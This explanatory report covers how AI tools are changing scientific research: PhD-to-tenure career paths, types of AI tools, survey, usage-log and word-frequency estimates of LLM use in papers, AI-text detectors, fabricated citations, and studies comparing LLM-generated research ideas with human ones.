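# AI in scientific research: effects on scientists' careers and on discovery

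## How research careers work and which AI tools scientists use

Artificial intelligence (AI) in scientific research means computer systems, most of them trained on large amounts of data, that do part of a scientist's work. Scientists use them to read the literature, look for research questions, draft grant proposals and papers, analyse data and, since about 2025, run whole projects. Young researchers have traditionally learned to do research and built their reputations through many of these tasks. If AI takes over these tasks, it may change who becomes a scientist as well as how fast science advances.

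### From PhD student to head of a group

A university research career starts with a PhD, for which a student does original research and writes it up as a dissertation. People who earned a science or engineering PhD at a US university in 2024 had spent a median of 5.6 years in the doctoral programme, according to *Median years to science and engineering research doctorate*, a table from NCSES, the US government's statistical office for science. The median was 5.3 years in engineering and 6.0 in the social sciences. In Britain and much of continental Europe, a PhD usually takes three or four years, often after a separate master's.

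Many graduates then become postdocs, taking a temporary research job under someone more senior. Ginther and Rosenbloom (2025), in *The Economics of Postdoctoral Researcher Positions*, use the official American definition, a "temporary and defined period of mentored, advanced training". How common postdocs are depends on the field. NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities* shows that in biology and the physical sciences, more than half of new American PhDs with a firm position in the country go into one. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* reports that the average postdoc in the life sciences lasted 4.1 years in 2015, up from less than three in 1970, and that about one postdoc in ten stays for more than eight years.

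PhD students and postdocs are a laboratory's junior scientists. Its head, often called the principal investigator, is an established scientist who has led at least one project and usually holds a faculty job. In the United States, a new faculty member normally starts as an assistant professor and has several years to earn tenure, a permanent post. In the personnel records used in *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024), faculty most often received tenure in year seven.

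In biomedicine, the clearest sign of independence is a researcher's first large grant in their own name. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, the standard grant of this kind is the R01. According to NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026), the median age of first-time winners of an R01 or its equivalent was 42 in fiscal year 2025, and 41 for those whose highest degree is a PhD. Someone who began a doctorate in their mid-twenties has by then been working towards that point for about fifteen years.

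Most scientists who set out to get a faculty job do not get one, though estimates of the odds vary widely. Duan, Memon and colleagues (2024), in *Where postdoctoral journeys lead*, linked a publication database to online CVs, followed 45,572 careers across all disciplines and many countries, and found that 41% of postdocs left academia. Ginther and Rosenbloom cite a much bleaker estimate, that only 17% of scientists who enter a postdoc end up in a tenure-track job. Much of the gap probably comes from which people and jobs each study counted. The 17% covers only people with American doctorates and only tenure-track posts, whereas Duan and colleagues counted faculty positions in general and left out careers that did not fit a simple path from PhD to postdoc to a job inside or outside the university.

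Industry is the other large employer. NCSES counted 20,469 people who finished an American doctorate in 2024 and had a job other than a postdoc lined up in the country. Of these, 40% were going to companies and 40% to academia. In engineering, only 14% were going to academia. Companies usually hire PhD graduates directly into salaried jobs with no end date. The company chooses the broad research questions and funds the work, so its scientists do not have to keep winning grants. They advance into management or senior technical grades when their managers judge their projects valuable to the business, and they may publish little. These jobs seldom require a postdoc, and Ginther and Rosenbloom report that former postdocs in biomedicine earned substantially less in later jobs than people who had not done one.

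### One project, from question to published paper

Suppose the head of a university laboratory that studies liver scarring suspects that a particular protein drives it. That suspicion is the start of a project, and such ideas usually come from the head. *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* describes the common pattern, in which a supervisor may give a beginner a first problem and researchers become freer to choose their own as they gain seniority. A postdoc interviewed for *Allonymous science*, a study of credit in nutrition research, recalled that four supervisors had written her PhD project before she applied for it. "I mostly did the execution," she said, though she later designed and carried out another study herself.

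Next, the student or postdoc who will do the work typically searches the published literature to check that the question is still open and to find methods that might answer it. The head of the group then writes a grant proposal that sets out the question, the plan, the early evidence and the cost. Junior members often contribute the early evidence and some of the text. The funder sends the proposal to a panel of other scientists, who score it against competing proposals, and the decision takes months.

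If the money arrives, the junior scientists start the experiments. They grow liver cells, block the protein and measure the scarring, and repeat the experiment when it fails, as it often does. They also analyse the data. Then the group writes a paper and sends it to a journal, whose editor asks two or three specialists to review it. These peer reviewers are normally unpaid and anonymous. If they ask for more experiments, the student does them and the head helps write the reply.

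This division of labour shows up in large sets of papers. Robinson-Garcia, Costas and colleagues (2020), in *Task specialization across research careers*, examined statements of who did what in 70,694 papers in medicine and the life sciences. Junior researchers, defined as those within five years of their first publication, were the most likely to perform experiments and analyse data. Both tasks became less common with seniority, while designing the study and writing it up became more common, at least until late in a career.

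Such statements are self-reported, and colleagues may be generous or forgetful. *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (Yang, Pei and Wu, 2025) instead infers who wrote each part of a paper from its LaTeX code. LaTeX is a typesetting system, used by many physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, in which authors define their own shortcuts. Authors tend to reuse the same shortcuts for years, which helps identify who wrote a passage. Across 411,808 papers, first authors' shortcuts appeared mainly in the methods and results, and last authors' in the introduction and discussion. The method works less well for beginners, who have few earlier papers from which to identify their habits, but the pattern matches what scientists report about themselves.

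The order of names on a paper matters for the same reason. In most laboratory sciences and in computing, the first author did most of the hands-on work and is often a student or postdoc, while the last author heads the group. Economists commonly list authors alphabetically, so readers can infer much less from the order.

### Labour in exchange for training

The head of a research group cannot do all of these experiments alone and could rarely afford experienced staff to do them. Junior scientists do the work in exchange for modest pay, training, their names on papers, and eventually a letter of recommendation. The letter matters because academic employers rely heavily on the opinions of people who have watched a candidate work.

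Ginther and Rosenbloom trace how postdoc positions in the United States have shifted from training toward employment. Universities created the first postdocs as fellowships for further study, but by 2023 only 14% of postdocs held a fellowship or traineeship, while 62% were paid from research grants, most of which belong to a faculty member. The person who trains a postdoc is therefore usually also their employer, and needs results before the grant runs out. The pay is low for people with a doctorate. NIH's stipend for its own postdoctoral fellows was $62,652 in the 2025 fiscal year.

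The number of postdocs at American universities grew from 18,101 in 1979 to a peak of 68,500 in 2019, though better counting explains part of the rise. Faculty posts grew much more slowly. Ginther and Rosenbloom conclude that postdocs have become central to how laboratories produce knowledge, but that the training has lost some of its value because so many postdocs leave for jobs that do not require it.

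Scientists disagree about the purpose of exchanging graduate students' labor for training. In an interview for *The Last Astronomers* (Sokol 2026), an article in the journal *Science*, New York University astrophysicist David Hogg argues that turning students into competent scientists is itself part of the purpose, and that they are not just a means of getting research done. A lab head who has a grant to renew may be inclined to see them as just a means. For most of the history of the modern laboratory, the two views were compatible because beginners learned by doing work the group needed.

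### What decides who advances

Hiring and promotion committees can seldom judge a specialist's work themselves, so they look at whether journals accepted the papers, other scientists cited them, and funders paid for more research. Sokol describes publishing quickly and accumulating many citations as the accepted proxy for quality, and that proxy determines who gets the resources to do research.

Duan and colleagues found that postdocs who published a "hit", a paper among the 5% most cited in its field in a given year, were far more likely to stay in academia than those who did not. A hit during the postdoc predicted staying in academia more strongly than one during the PhD, and people whose publishing rate fell between the two stages were more likely to leave. These are correlations, and an able scientist in a well-equipped laboratory would be more likely both to write a hit and to find a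 job. Luck also plays a part, since some postdocs inherit projects that do not work out.

Rules for promotion to more senior posts have the same emphasis. For *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, Lim, D’Ippoliti and colleagues (2025) collected 532 policies on promotion to full professor from 121 countries. Research output was the most common criterion, at 97%, as Times Higher Education reported in *Global South professorial promotions ‘rely too much on metrics’*. The policies covering about three-quarters of researchers don't explicitly mention citations, according to the Global Young Academy (2025), whose members led the study, but committees can still look them up.

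A grant pays for students and postdocs, who produce papers, which support the next application. Early-stage investigators did nearly as well as established ones at NIH in 2023, with funding rates of 29.8% and 31.9% respectively (NIH, 2026). But the number of scientists winning a first R01 or equivalent grant fell from 2,254 in 2024 to 1,735 in 2025, partly because NIH began to pay for more grants in full at the outset, which leaves less money for new ones.

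Scientists also eventually have to move from doing the work to directing it. Robinson-Garcia and colleagues sorted researchers by their usual role and checked who was still publishing at the next career stage. Among researchers five to fifteen years past their first paper, 84% of those who mostly led projects reached the next stage, compared with 30% of those who specialised in experiments and analysis. Yet 98% of those who reached the last stage had begun as hands-on specialists. The exact gap between leaders and specialists is uncertain because the study used a statistical model to infer most of the roles, partly from author order.

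### Three kinds of AI tool

Scientists use the word AI for tools that have little in common. The oldest kind is the specialised model, which does one scientific task. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, but it cannot summarise a paper or draft a proposal. The version that won an international prediction contest in 2020 has been free for biologists to use since 2021. It gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction, so biologists know which parts to check by experiment.

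The second kind, the LLM assistant, can do both. A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on text. It can read, write, code and answer questions. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the best-known assistant built on an LLM, in November 2022. Scientists could use it at once because it needed no programming or special data. The user asks a question, reads the answer, and decides what to do next.

The user of an AI agent sets a goal, and the agent works out the steps. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes an agent as a system built on an LLM that can plan, divide a task into parts, use databases and other software, and correct its own errors along the way. Its example is the company's own Co-Scientist, which takes a research problem and directs several subordinate agents to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, then try again. An agent can also use a specialised model such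 as AlphaFold. *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* (张, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, reports that outside researchers were trying Co-Scientist in 2024, Google announced it in February 2025, and *Nature* published the work in May 2026, alongside work on a similar system called Robin. Agents have since become harder to distinguish from assistants, because ChatGPT and its rivals can now search the web and run code on their own.

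At the end of 2026, agents can take on every step of a research project that is done on a computer. *Autonomous scientific discovery* (Guo, Di and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that connect reading, hypotheses, experiment planning and data analysis in one loop. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the largest trial so far, in which agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks and reviewed one another's work, while people supplied the topics, computers and budgets. Agents are not yet dependable at this work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November that, by OpenAI's own figure, agents finish 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided.

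Work with physical materials is harder to hand over to AI. In a July 2026 test, an agent called Biomni planned a gene-editing experiment, from the DNA sequence to the check that the edit had worked, but a person had to carry it out. Some companies are building robotic laboratories to do such work, but these suit only some fields, and cells grow no faster in them than they do elsewhere.

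## How many scientists use AI, for which tasks, and how use is measured

Nobody keeps a count of the scientists who use AI, so researchers estimate it by surveying scientists, analysing AI companies' records, or searching published papers for words that LLMs favour. Their results differ because they measure different things. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google and outside economists, surveyed more than 600 scientists and found that nearly half used some form of AI every day. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimated that 89% of biomedical papers had LLM help in December 2025. That 89% includes papers by scientists who rarely use AI, such as someone who asks ChatGPT to edit one paragraph a year.

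### What scientists report

Surveys can detect uses that leave no mark on a paper, such as asking a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar method, and can record respondents' age, field and rank. But the results depend heavily on the wording of the questions. In surveys that Holzwarth and colleagues collected, 20% of 3,838 postdocs used LLMs to refine text in summer 2023. In spring 2024, 28% of 5,229 researchers had used AI to edit a paper, but only 8% had used it to write a first draft. By mid-2025, more than 70% of respondents to a survey by the publisher Wiley were using AI for help with writing. Use clearly rose, but the surveys differed in their questions and respondents, so they give no reliable rate of growth.

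Scientists who have tried an AI tool also may not use it regularly. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026 for *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026). Of these, 81% had tried a chatbot in their research, mostly to write code or edit prose. Only 20% had adopted coding agents, which write and run the analysis code themselves.

Scientists who are curious about AI are probably more likely to answer a survey about it, which would inflate estimates of its use. But respondents may also underreport their use out of embarrassment, and Holzwarth and colleagues suspect that people use LLMs more than they admit.

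### What the companies' logs show

Usage logs record what people typed, so they don't depend on users' memory or honesty, but they seldom identify which users are scientists. OpenAI (2026) counted roughly 1.3 million people a week who used ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, but that figure includes students and engineers. Each company also sees only the use of its own product. If a biologist drafts in Claude and codes in ChatGPT, neither company sees all of her use, and neither can tell whether an answer ended up in a paper.

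Codreanu and colleagues looked for scientists' conversations in about 15 million anonymised interactions with Gemini, Google's LLM. A classifier first removed conversations that were unrelated to work or were part of someone's education. A filter then kept only the occupations in which research is concentrated. Many people in those occupations do no research, so another classifier, built on the OECD's definition of research, picked out the scientific work. Each step can introduce errors. For example, a PhD student's question about statistics may be mistaken for homework and removed.

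Codreanu and colleagues found that people in scientific occupations used Gemini more than their share of employment would predict, mainly for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts. They also listed more than 2,600 specialised models, from protein structure to weather forecasting, and found that scientists use these differently, to predict, generate and classify data within one field. The scientists surveyed used specialised models about as much as coding assistants, so chatbot logs miss a large part of AI use in science, as do methods that detect AI in a paper's prose. Respondents also reported saving nearly seven hours a week and having a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Google sells Gemini, and most of the authors, including the three who led the study, work for Google or Google DeepMind.

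In *Science at the Frontier*, OpenAI researchers Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 users known to be academic scientists. All had joined ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, a free plan that OpenAI launched in July 2026. The researchers also surveyed 251 of these scientists. To protect privacy, software sorted the messages by task, and the researchers saw only the categories.

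Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a summary by a Chinese technology outlet, gives 28% for reading and learning and 27% for writing and communication. It also explains the study's most widely quoted figure, that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas. That figure counts anyone who sent at least three such messages during the study, which is a low threshold. Scientists asked ChatGPT to improve an idea in about 36% of these messages, gave it a specific question to help with in 35%, and asked it to propose the question in 23%.

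More than a quarter of the scientists used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, according to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许悦, 2026), a Chinese account of *Nature*'s report on the study. Elisabeth Bik, a consultant on scientific integrity, found this worrying because many journals restrict or forbid AI in peer review. Nobody read the messages, so it is hard to know how many of these manuscripts were confidential submissions and how many were the scientists' own or their colleagues' drafts.

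Scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of all requests and 38% of writing requests. About 45% of survey respondents named the time it took to check and correct output as a difficulty, more than named any other. Most requests were for small tasks. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, OpenAI estimated how long a person would need to complete each scientific request it received in June and July 2026. Only about 7% of requests from the heaviest users in each field were for work that would take a person four hours or more, compared with 3.5% of requests from other researchers.

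The figure of 68% cannot be generalized to all scientists. The study's 1,819 participants had to apply or be invited by a colleague who had been accepted. They also had to work at a university with a high level of research activity, and applicants had to describe how they intended to use AI. The study compares seven fields, from biology to mathematics, and leaves out medicine and the social sciences. All three authors work for OpenAI, one of them as a contractor. The company has committed more than $250 million to supporting outside research and plans to give 100,000 researchers free access, so it has an interest in showing that scientists find ChatGPT useful. The ranking of tasks is probably more trustworthy than the 68% figure, because enthusiasm for AI has more effect on how much people use it than on what they use it for.

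Outsiders can rarely check such work. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which analyses 207,000 research sessions, also comes from the company that holds the data. In a recent pilot, Anthropic let three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and the non-profit METR, run their own analyses of roughly 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. The company believes nobody had done this before with an AI company's usage data.

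### Estimating AI use from word frequencies

Anyone can estimate LLM use from published text, because LLMs use some words, such as "delves", more often than people do. A single "delves" doesn't prove that an LLM was used, but the excess of such words across thousands of papers shows roughly how much of the text LLMs wrote or reworked.

The usual method treats a large set of new papers as a mixture of human and LLM sentences. Researchers first measure how often each word appears in sentences from before ChatGPT. Then they have an LLM rewrite old texts and measure how often the same words appear in its sentences. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, for example, had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023. The LLM share, α, is the fraction of sentences in the new papers that must have come from the LLM to produce the frequencies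 observed there:

observed = (1 − α) × human + α × LLM

Suppose a word appears in 2% of human sentences, 10% of LLM sentences and 3.2% of the sentences in this year's papers. Then:

3.2% = (1 − α) × 2% + α × 10%

α = (3.2 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2) = 0.15

The frequencies in human and LLM writing differ by 8 points. The observed frequency has moved 1.2 points from the human level toward the LLM level, so an LLM wrote or reworked about 15% of the sentences.

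A single word may become popular for reasons unrelated to AI, so researchers combine many words. For each sentence, they calculate the probability, P, that a human would produce that pattern of present and absent words, and the probability, Q, that the LLM would. If the LLM wrote a share α of the sentences, the probability of the sentence is (1 − α) × P + α × Q. A computer tries values of α between 0 and 1 and keeps the one that makes the whole set of sentences most probable. With only one word, this procedure gives the same 15% as the simple equation.

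The method works well when its two benchmarks are right. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports an error below 3.5% in tests on sets of 30,000 sentences with a known LLM share. Outside such tests, nobody knows which LLM scientists used or what they asked it to do. Two teams that applied mixture models to computer science abstracts from early 2024 got 35% and 18%, and Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the difference to the models and prompts behind each benchmark.

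New models can distort the estimate in the same way. If scientists in the example had switched to an LLM that uses the word in only 6% of its sentences, the true share would be 1.2 ÷ 4, or 30%, and the estimate from the old benchmark would be only half that. Changes in people's own writing can also distort the estimate. If scientists had picked up the word from reading AI text and now used it in 2.6% of their own sentences, the true share would be only about 8%. Other authors avoid words widely known as signs of AI, which hides some use.

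The human benchmark can also be wrong for particular groups, because writing styles already differed by country and field before ChatGPT. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) therefore compares estimates from one pooled benchmark with estimates from a separate benchmark for each country and field. It also applies both methods to papers from 2021, when AI use was practically zero, so any use they appear to find is an error.

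Holzwarth and colleagues estimate LLM use without having to simulate the text that scientists' LLMs produce. They take 379 words that became more common after ChatGPT, project each word's 2018 to 2022 trend forward, and measure how far its actual frequency exceeds the projection. The word "these" was projected to appear in 33% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025 but appeared in 50%. Even if every abstract edited by an LLM contained the word, the extra 17 points would have to come from the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it. An LLM therefore helped with at least 17 ÷ 67, or 25%, of abstracts. The bound is closer to the true share when it is based on a set of words, at least one of which appears in nearly every text an LLM has edited.

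With such sets, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that LLMs had helped with 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers for that month. A paper can count even if an LLM reworked only one paragraph, so these shares differ from α. To compare parts of a paper fairly, they took random passages of 255 words and found that LLMs had helped with 68% of those from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections. The weak point is the projection, which gets less reliable with every year since 2022, but the result roughly agrees with Wiley's figure of over 70% for mid-2025.

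### Detectors that judge a single text

Word frequencies are almost useless for judging whether any one paper contains AI text, so journals and universities use trained detectors. A developer trains a neural network on many texts labelled as human or AI until it can tell them apart, partly by patterns that no one could list. The network then scores each new text, and the detector flags it as AI if the score passes a threshold. A false positive is a human text flagged as AI, and a false negative is an AI text that the detector misses. Moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other.

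Pangram is among the most accurate of these products. Its maker's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) reports 99% accuracy. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), an independent comparison, found that only Pangram, of the tools tested, could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy. According to Chicago Booth, the human-written passages came from novels, news, reviews, blogs and résumés, so the test did not cover scientific prose.

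*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested the AI-text detector Pangram on 5,000 human abstracts, and it wrongly flagged only one. But it classified many AI-rewritten abstracts as fully human, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences, and the rate depended strongly on which LLM version had rewritten them. Developers train detectors on the output of existing models, so each new release can make a detector less accurate until it is retrained.

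Accusing one author of using AI is therefore much safer than estimating how much of the literature contains AI text. If Pangram flagged 20% of a set of health abstracts and missed AI text at the rate in that test, the true share would be closer to 36%. Missed text also distorts comparisons between fields, because a detector that misses a larger share of AI text in medicine than in sociology will understate AI use more in medicine.

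Detectors are also poor at measuring how much an LLM contributed to a text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested the detector Pangram on abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged none of the originals, but it flagged 64% of them after an LLM had lightly edited them. Those flags are errors only if the rules allow light editing. Pangram missed more than 96% of full AI rewrites after they were run through software designed to make them look human.

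This matters most for scientists who write in a second language, whose work early detectors often wrongly flagged. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, recounts a test of seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, in which the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% on average. The rate fell to 11.6% after the testers used AI to make the essays sound more native. The problem persists, but its severity now depends on the detector. On academic texts from 2018 to 2022 by non-native writers, the detectors in *Style as a Confound* (2026) had false-positive rates from under 1% to nearly 100%. The worst were simple ones that measure how predictable each word is, because writers with a smaller vocabulary use more predictable words. Translation is a separate problem. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that Pangram's maker lists AI translations as outside the scope of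 version 4.1. Its error rates therefore do not apply to a scientist who writes a paper in Portuguese and translates it into English with an LLM.

### Which scientists use AI most

LLM use differs greatly by native language. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that in 2025 an LLM helped with 37% of biomedical papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% of those from elsewhere. The estimates were highest for South Korea (85%) and China (82%) and lowest for Britain (28%). The method may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because 92% of papers from English-speaking countries already contained at least one of the marker words in 2022, which leaves little room for an increase to show. But a gap in this direction makes sense, since authors elsewhere gain the most from help with English, and their use of the marker words rose almost to the level of English-speaking countries in three years.

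Career stage adds to the effect of language. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) takes its title from its main finding, which comes from applying the mixture method to biomedical papers. Junior scientists do much of the analysis and some of the writing in a laboratory, so they have more opportunities to use an LLM. But a paper usually has several authors, and its text does not show which of them used an LLM.

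Computer science was ahead of other fields early on. Holzwarth and colleagues list September 2024 estimates of the LLM share as 23% in computer science abstracts and 9% in abstracts from the *Nature* family of journals. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) found the fastest growth in the physical sciences, in countries where English is not the main language, and in journals that make most of their papers free to read.

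Coding agents have spread differently from AI writing because their users need to be comfortable with code. In Anthropic's survey of social scientists, people with typically male names were twice as likely to use coding agents as people with typically female names. First names are only a rough guide to gender, and the survey does not show whether the gap comes from differences in methods, confidence, or time to learn the tools.

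### How few authors disclose it

Most journals allow authors to use AI if they declare it, according to the ethicist Sebastian Porsdam Mann, quoted by 许悦, but few authors declare it. A study by He and Bu of 5,114 journals found that 70% had an AI policy, which in most cases required disclosure. AI-assisted writing grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, about one in a thousand, declared AI use.

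Some of the missing declarations may be allowed, because some publishers don't ask authors to declare AI used only to polish language. But to explain the whole gap, that exemption would have to cover nearly all of those 75,000 papers. If even a tenth of them had needed a declaration, about 99% of that tenth lacked one.

*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) compared disclosure of LLM use with detection in 7,251 medical articles published since January 2022. A detector rated 195 (2.7%) as more than 10% AI-generated, and only six of those included a disclosure. The 2.7% is far below Holzwarth and colleagues' estimates, partly because it includes articles from before ChatGPT and ignores light editing. The detector's misses probably also account for some of the difference, since it did not flag nine of the 15 articles that disclosed LLM use.

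## Using AI to search the literature and choose research questions

Before choosing a research question, scientists have to read about what others have found. Many now use LLMs for much of that reading, and some also use them to suggest questions.

### How an AI literature search works

Suppose the student in the liver laboratory asks an AI search tool whether anyone has already blocked her protein in liver cells. The tool first turns her question into several search queries. If older papers use another name for the protein and the queries omit that name, the search will miss those papers.

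The tool then runs the queries on a database of papers. Many tools search by embedding as well as by keyword. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts on similar subjects have similar embeddings, so a question about liver scarring can lead to a paper that uses only the term "hepatic fibrosis". No search can find a paper missing from the database, and for papers behind a paywall the database may hold only the abstract.

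A search usually finds too many papers for the LLM to read, so the tool ranks them and passes on only the top few. If a crucial paper is ranked 200th, the LLM won't read it. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI search tools favour highly cited papers. However, Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists who use LLMs cite newer and less-cited work than other scientists do.

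Next, the LLM summarises the papers it was given. It may present a result from mice as if it came from patients, or leave out the conditions under which the result held. Vivek Natarajan, one of the leaders of Co-Scientist, told Google DeepMind that one made-up claim on page ten can invalidate a whole report. Catching such a claim can require deep scientific expertise.

Finally, the tool attaches references to its claims. The cited paper may not support the claim, or may not exist. An LLM that answers without searching generates references by predicting likely words, as it does with any other text, so it can combine a real author, a real journal and a plausible title into a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. A tool that searches first can copy the reference from a real record, which makes invented references less likely.

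Invented references are the easiest of these errors to count, because anyone can check whether a paper exists. Counting missed papers requires a complete list of what the tool should have found, and counting misreported findings requires reading the originals. Reliable rates for those two errors are much harder to get, even though those errors are more likely to mislead a student.

### Invented references in published papers

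*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. The share of papers found to contain one rose tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. A second study, covering four large collections of papers, estimated that about 147,000 fabricated references appeared in 2025 alone. This figure is much larger, probably because it covers more fields and is an estimate of the total rather than a count of detected cases.

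Smaller studies show the same trend. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) checked every paper from three leading computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers contained at least one invented reference, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a large computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. It counted only references that its researchers had confirmed by hand were invented.

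These figures understate how often AI tools invent references, because careful authors delete the ones they notice. The figures also don't prove that an LLM invented each reference, but *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) supports the connection, since it found more invented references in papers with stronger signs of AI writing. Papers by a single author or a small team also had substantially higher rates than those by larger teams, possibly because fewer people had checked the list.

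### Asking an LLM whether an idea is new

Scientists often search the literature to find out whether a question is still open. LLMs judge this unreliably, even when they have the relevant papers. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) gave several LLMs a research idea, the related papers and a scoring guide. The models were strongly biased against the verdict "not novel" and usually found some novelty in ideas that had none.

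The wording of the prompt also affects how well a model judges novelty. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), one change to the prompt raised GPT-5.4's score on a test of novelty judgement by 15.6 points, and another lowered it by 37. The student in the liver laboratory would therefore learn little from an AI's answer that her idea is new. A list of the most similar papers would be more useful, because she could read them and judge for herself.

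### How scientists divide the choice of questions with AI

In the messages about research ideas in OpenAI's logs, scientists usually supplied the question or idea themselves. They asked ChatGPT to propose one in less than a quarter of these messages. Liao and colleagues found that scientists often asked ChatGPT what to investigate when they were still exploring a research direction. Once they were developing a specific question, they typically supplied it themselves and asked ChatGPT to improve or evaluate it.

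The logs don't show how many of ChatGPT's suggestions became research. According to 许悦, Liao told *Nature* that the share of AI-generated ideas that end up in papers is still an open question. The scientists seem to value AI more for carrying out research than for choosing research questions. Of the 367 reasons they gave for expecting AI to affect the pace of discovery, about half concerned finishing tasks faster and 23% concerned finding more promising questions, according to 智东西.

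### How good are an LLM's ideas?

The best-known early experiment is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). For the study, 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with text, each wrote one research idea for pay. An agent built on the LLM Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. Expert reviewers, who did not know which ideas came from the agent, rated its ideas as more novel (5.64 out of 10, against 4.84 for the researchers' ideas) and about as feasible.

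The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Of the 49 researchers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the researchers placed their idea only in the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also often disagreed. When they were split into two groups, the groups agreed on which ideas were among the best or worst only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the same Stanford group (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) then tested what happened when people carried the ideas out. They randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers, using 24 of the LLM's ideas and 19 of the human ones. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. New reviewers scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

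| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | LLM ideas, before | LLM ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the LLM's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The LLM's ideas ended up scoring slightly lower, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. The drop probably occurred because reviewers of the written ideas had paid little attention to practicality. In the 2024 experiment, an idea's overall score rose with its novelty but had almost no relation to its feasibility. Once the projects were done, reviewers could see whether the methods worked.

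Si and colleagues did not let participants change the core of an idea, which scientists normally do when an idea starts to fail. The model they used is also now old. More recent comparisons use newer models or cover more fields, but they evaluate only the written ideas, without testing them.

In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) had students or postdocs and three LLMs from mid-2025 write one-page plans for the same eight projects. Four senior physicists, who did not know who had written each plan, gave the human plans an average of 3.52 out of 5 and the AI plans 3.51. Experts had supplied each project's goal, so the study tested planning more than choosing a research question.

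*Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) compared student teams that used AI with teams that did not. Human reviewers found no significant difference in the quality of the teams' 70 proposals, and both groups improved when they revised their work a week later. But the two groups worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases, so differences between the questions could have hidden a benefit or harm from AI.

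Bao and colleagues ran a far larger test. They extracted the scientific puzzle behind each of 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They had 26 LLMs propose hypotheses without seeing the authors' own, then invited the authors to rate some of them and received 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Authors were most willing to pursue hypotheses they thought were probably true, and this counted more than twice as much as novelty. They also preferred ideas that resembled their own.

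The authors knew that AI had written the hypotheses, so their ratings may partly reflect their opinion of AI. Still, their preferences suggest that scientists will tend to choose the less adventurous ideas an LLM offers.

### How varied are the ideas?

An LLM can produce thousands of ideas, but many may be nearly the same. In the 2024 experiment, an LLM generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic, and an idea counted as a duplicate if its embedding was too close to that of an earlier one. Only 200 of the 4,000 were distinct, and each new batch added fewer distinct ideas.

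Bao and colleagues found that ordinary chat models proposed similar hypotheses, while newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, proposed hypotheses about as varied as those of human authors.

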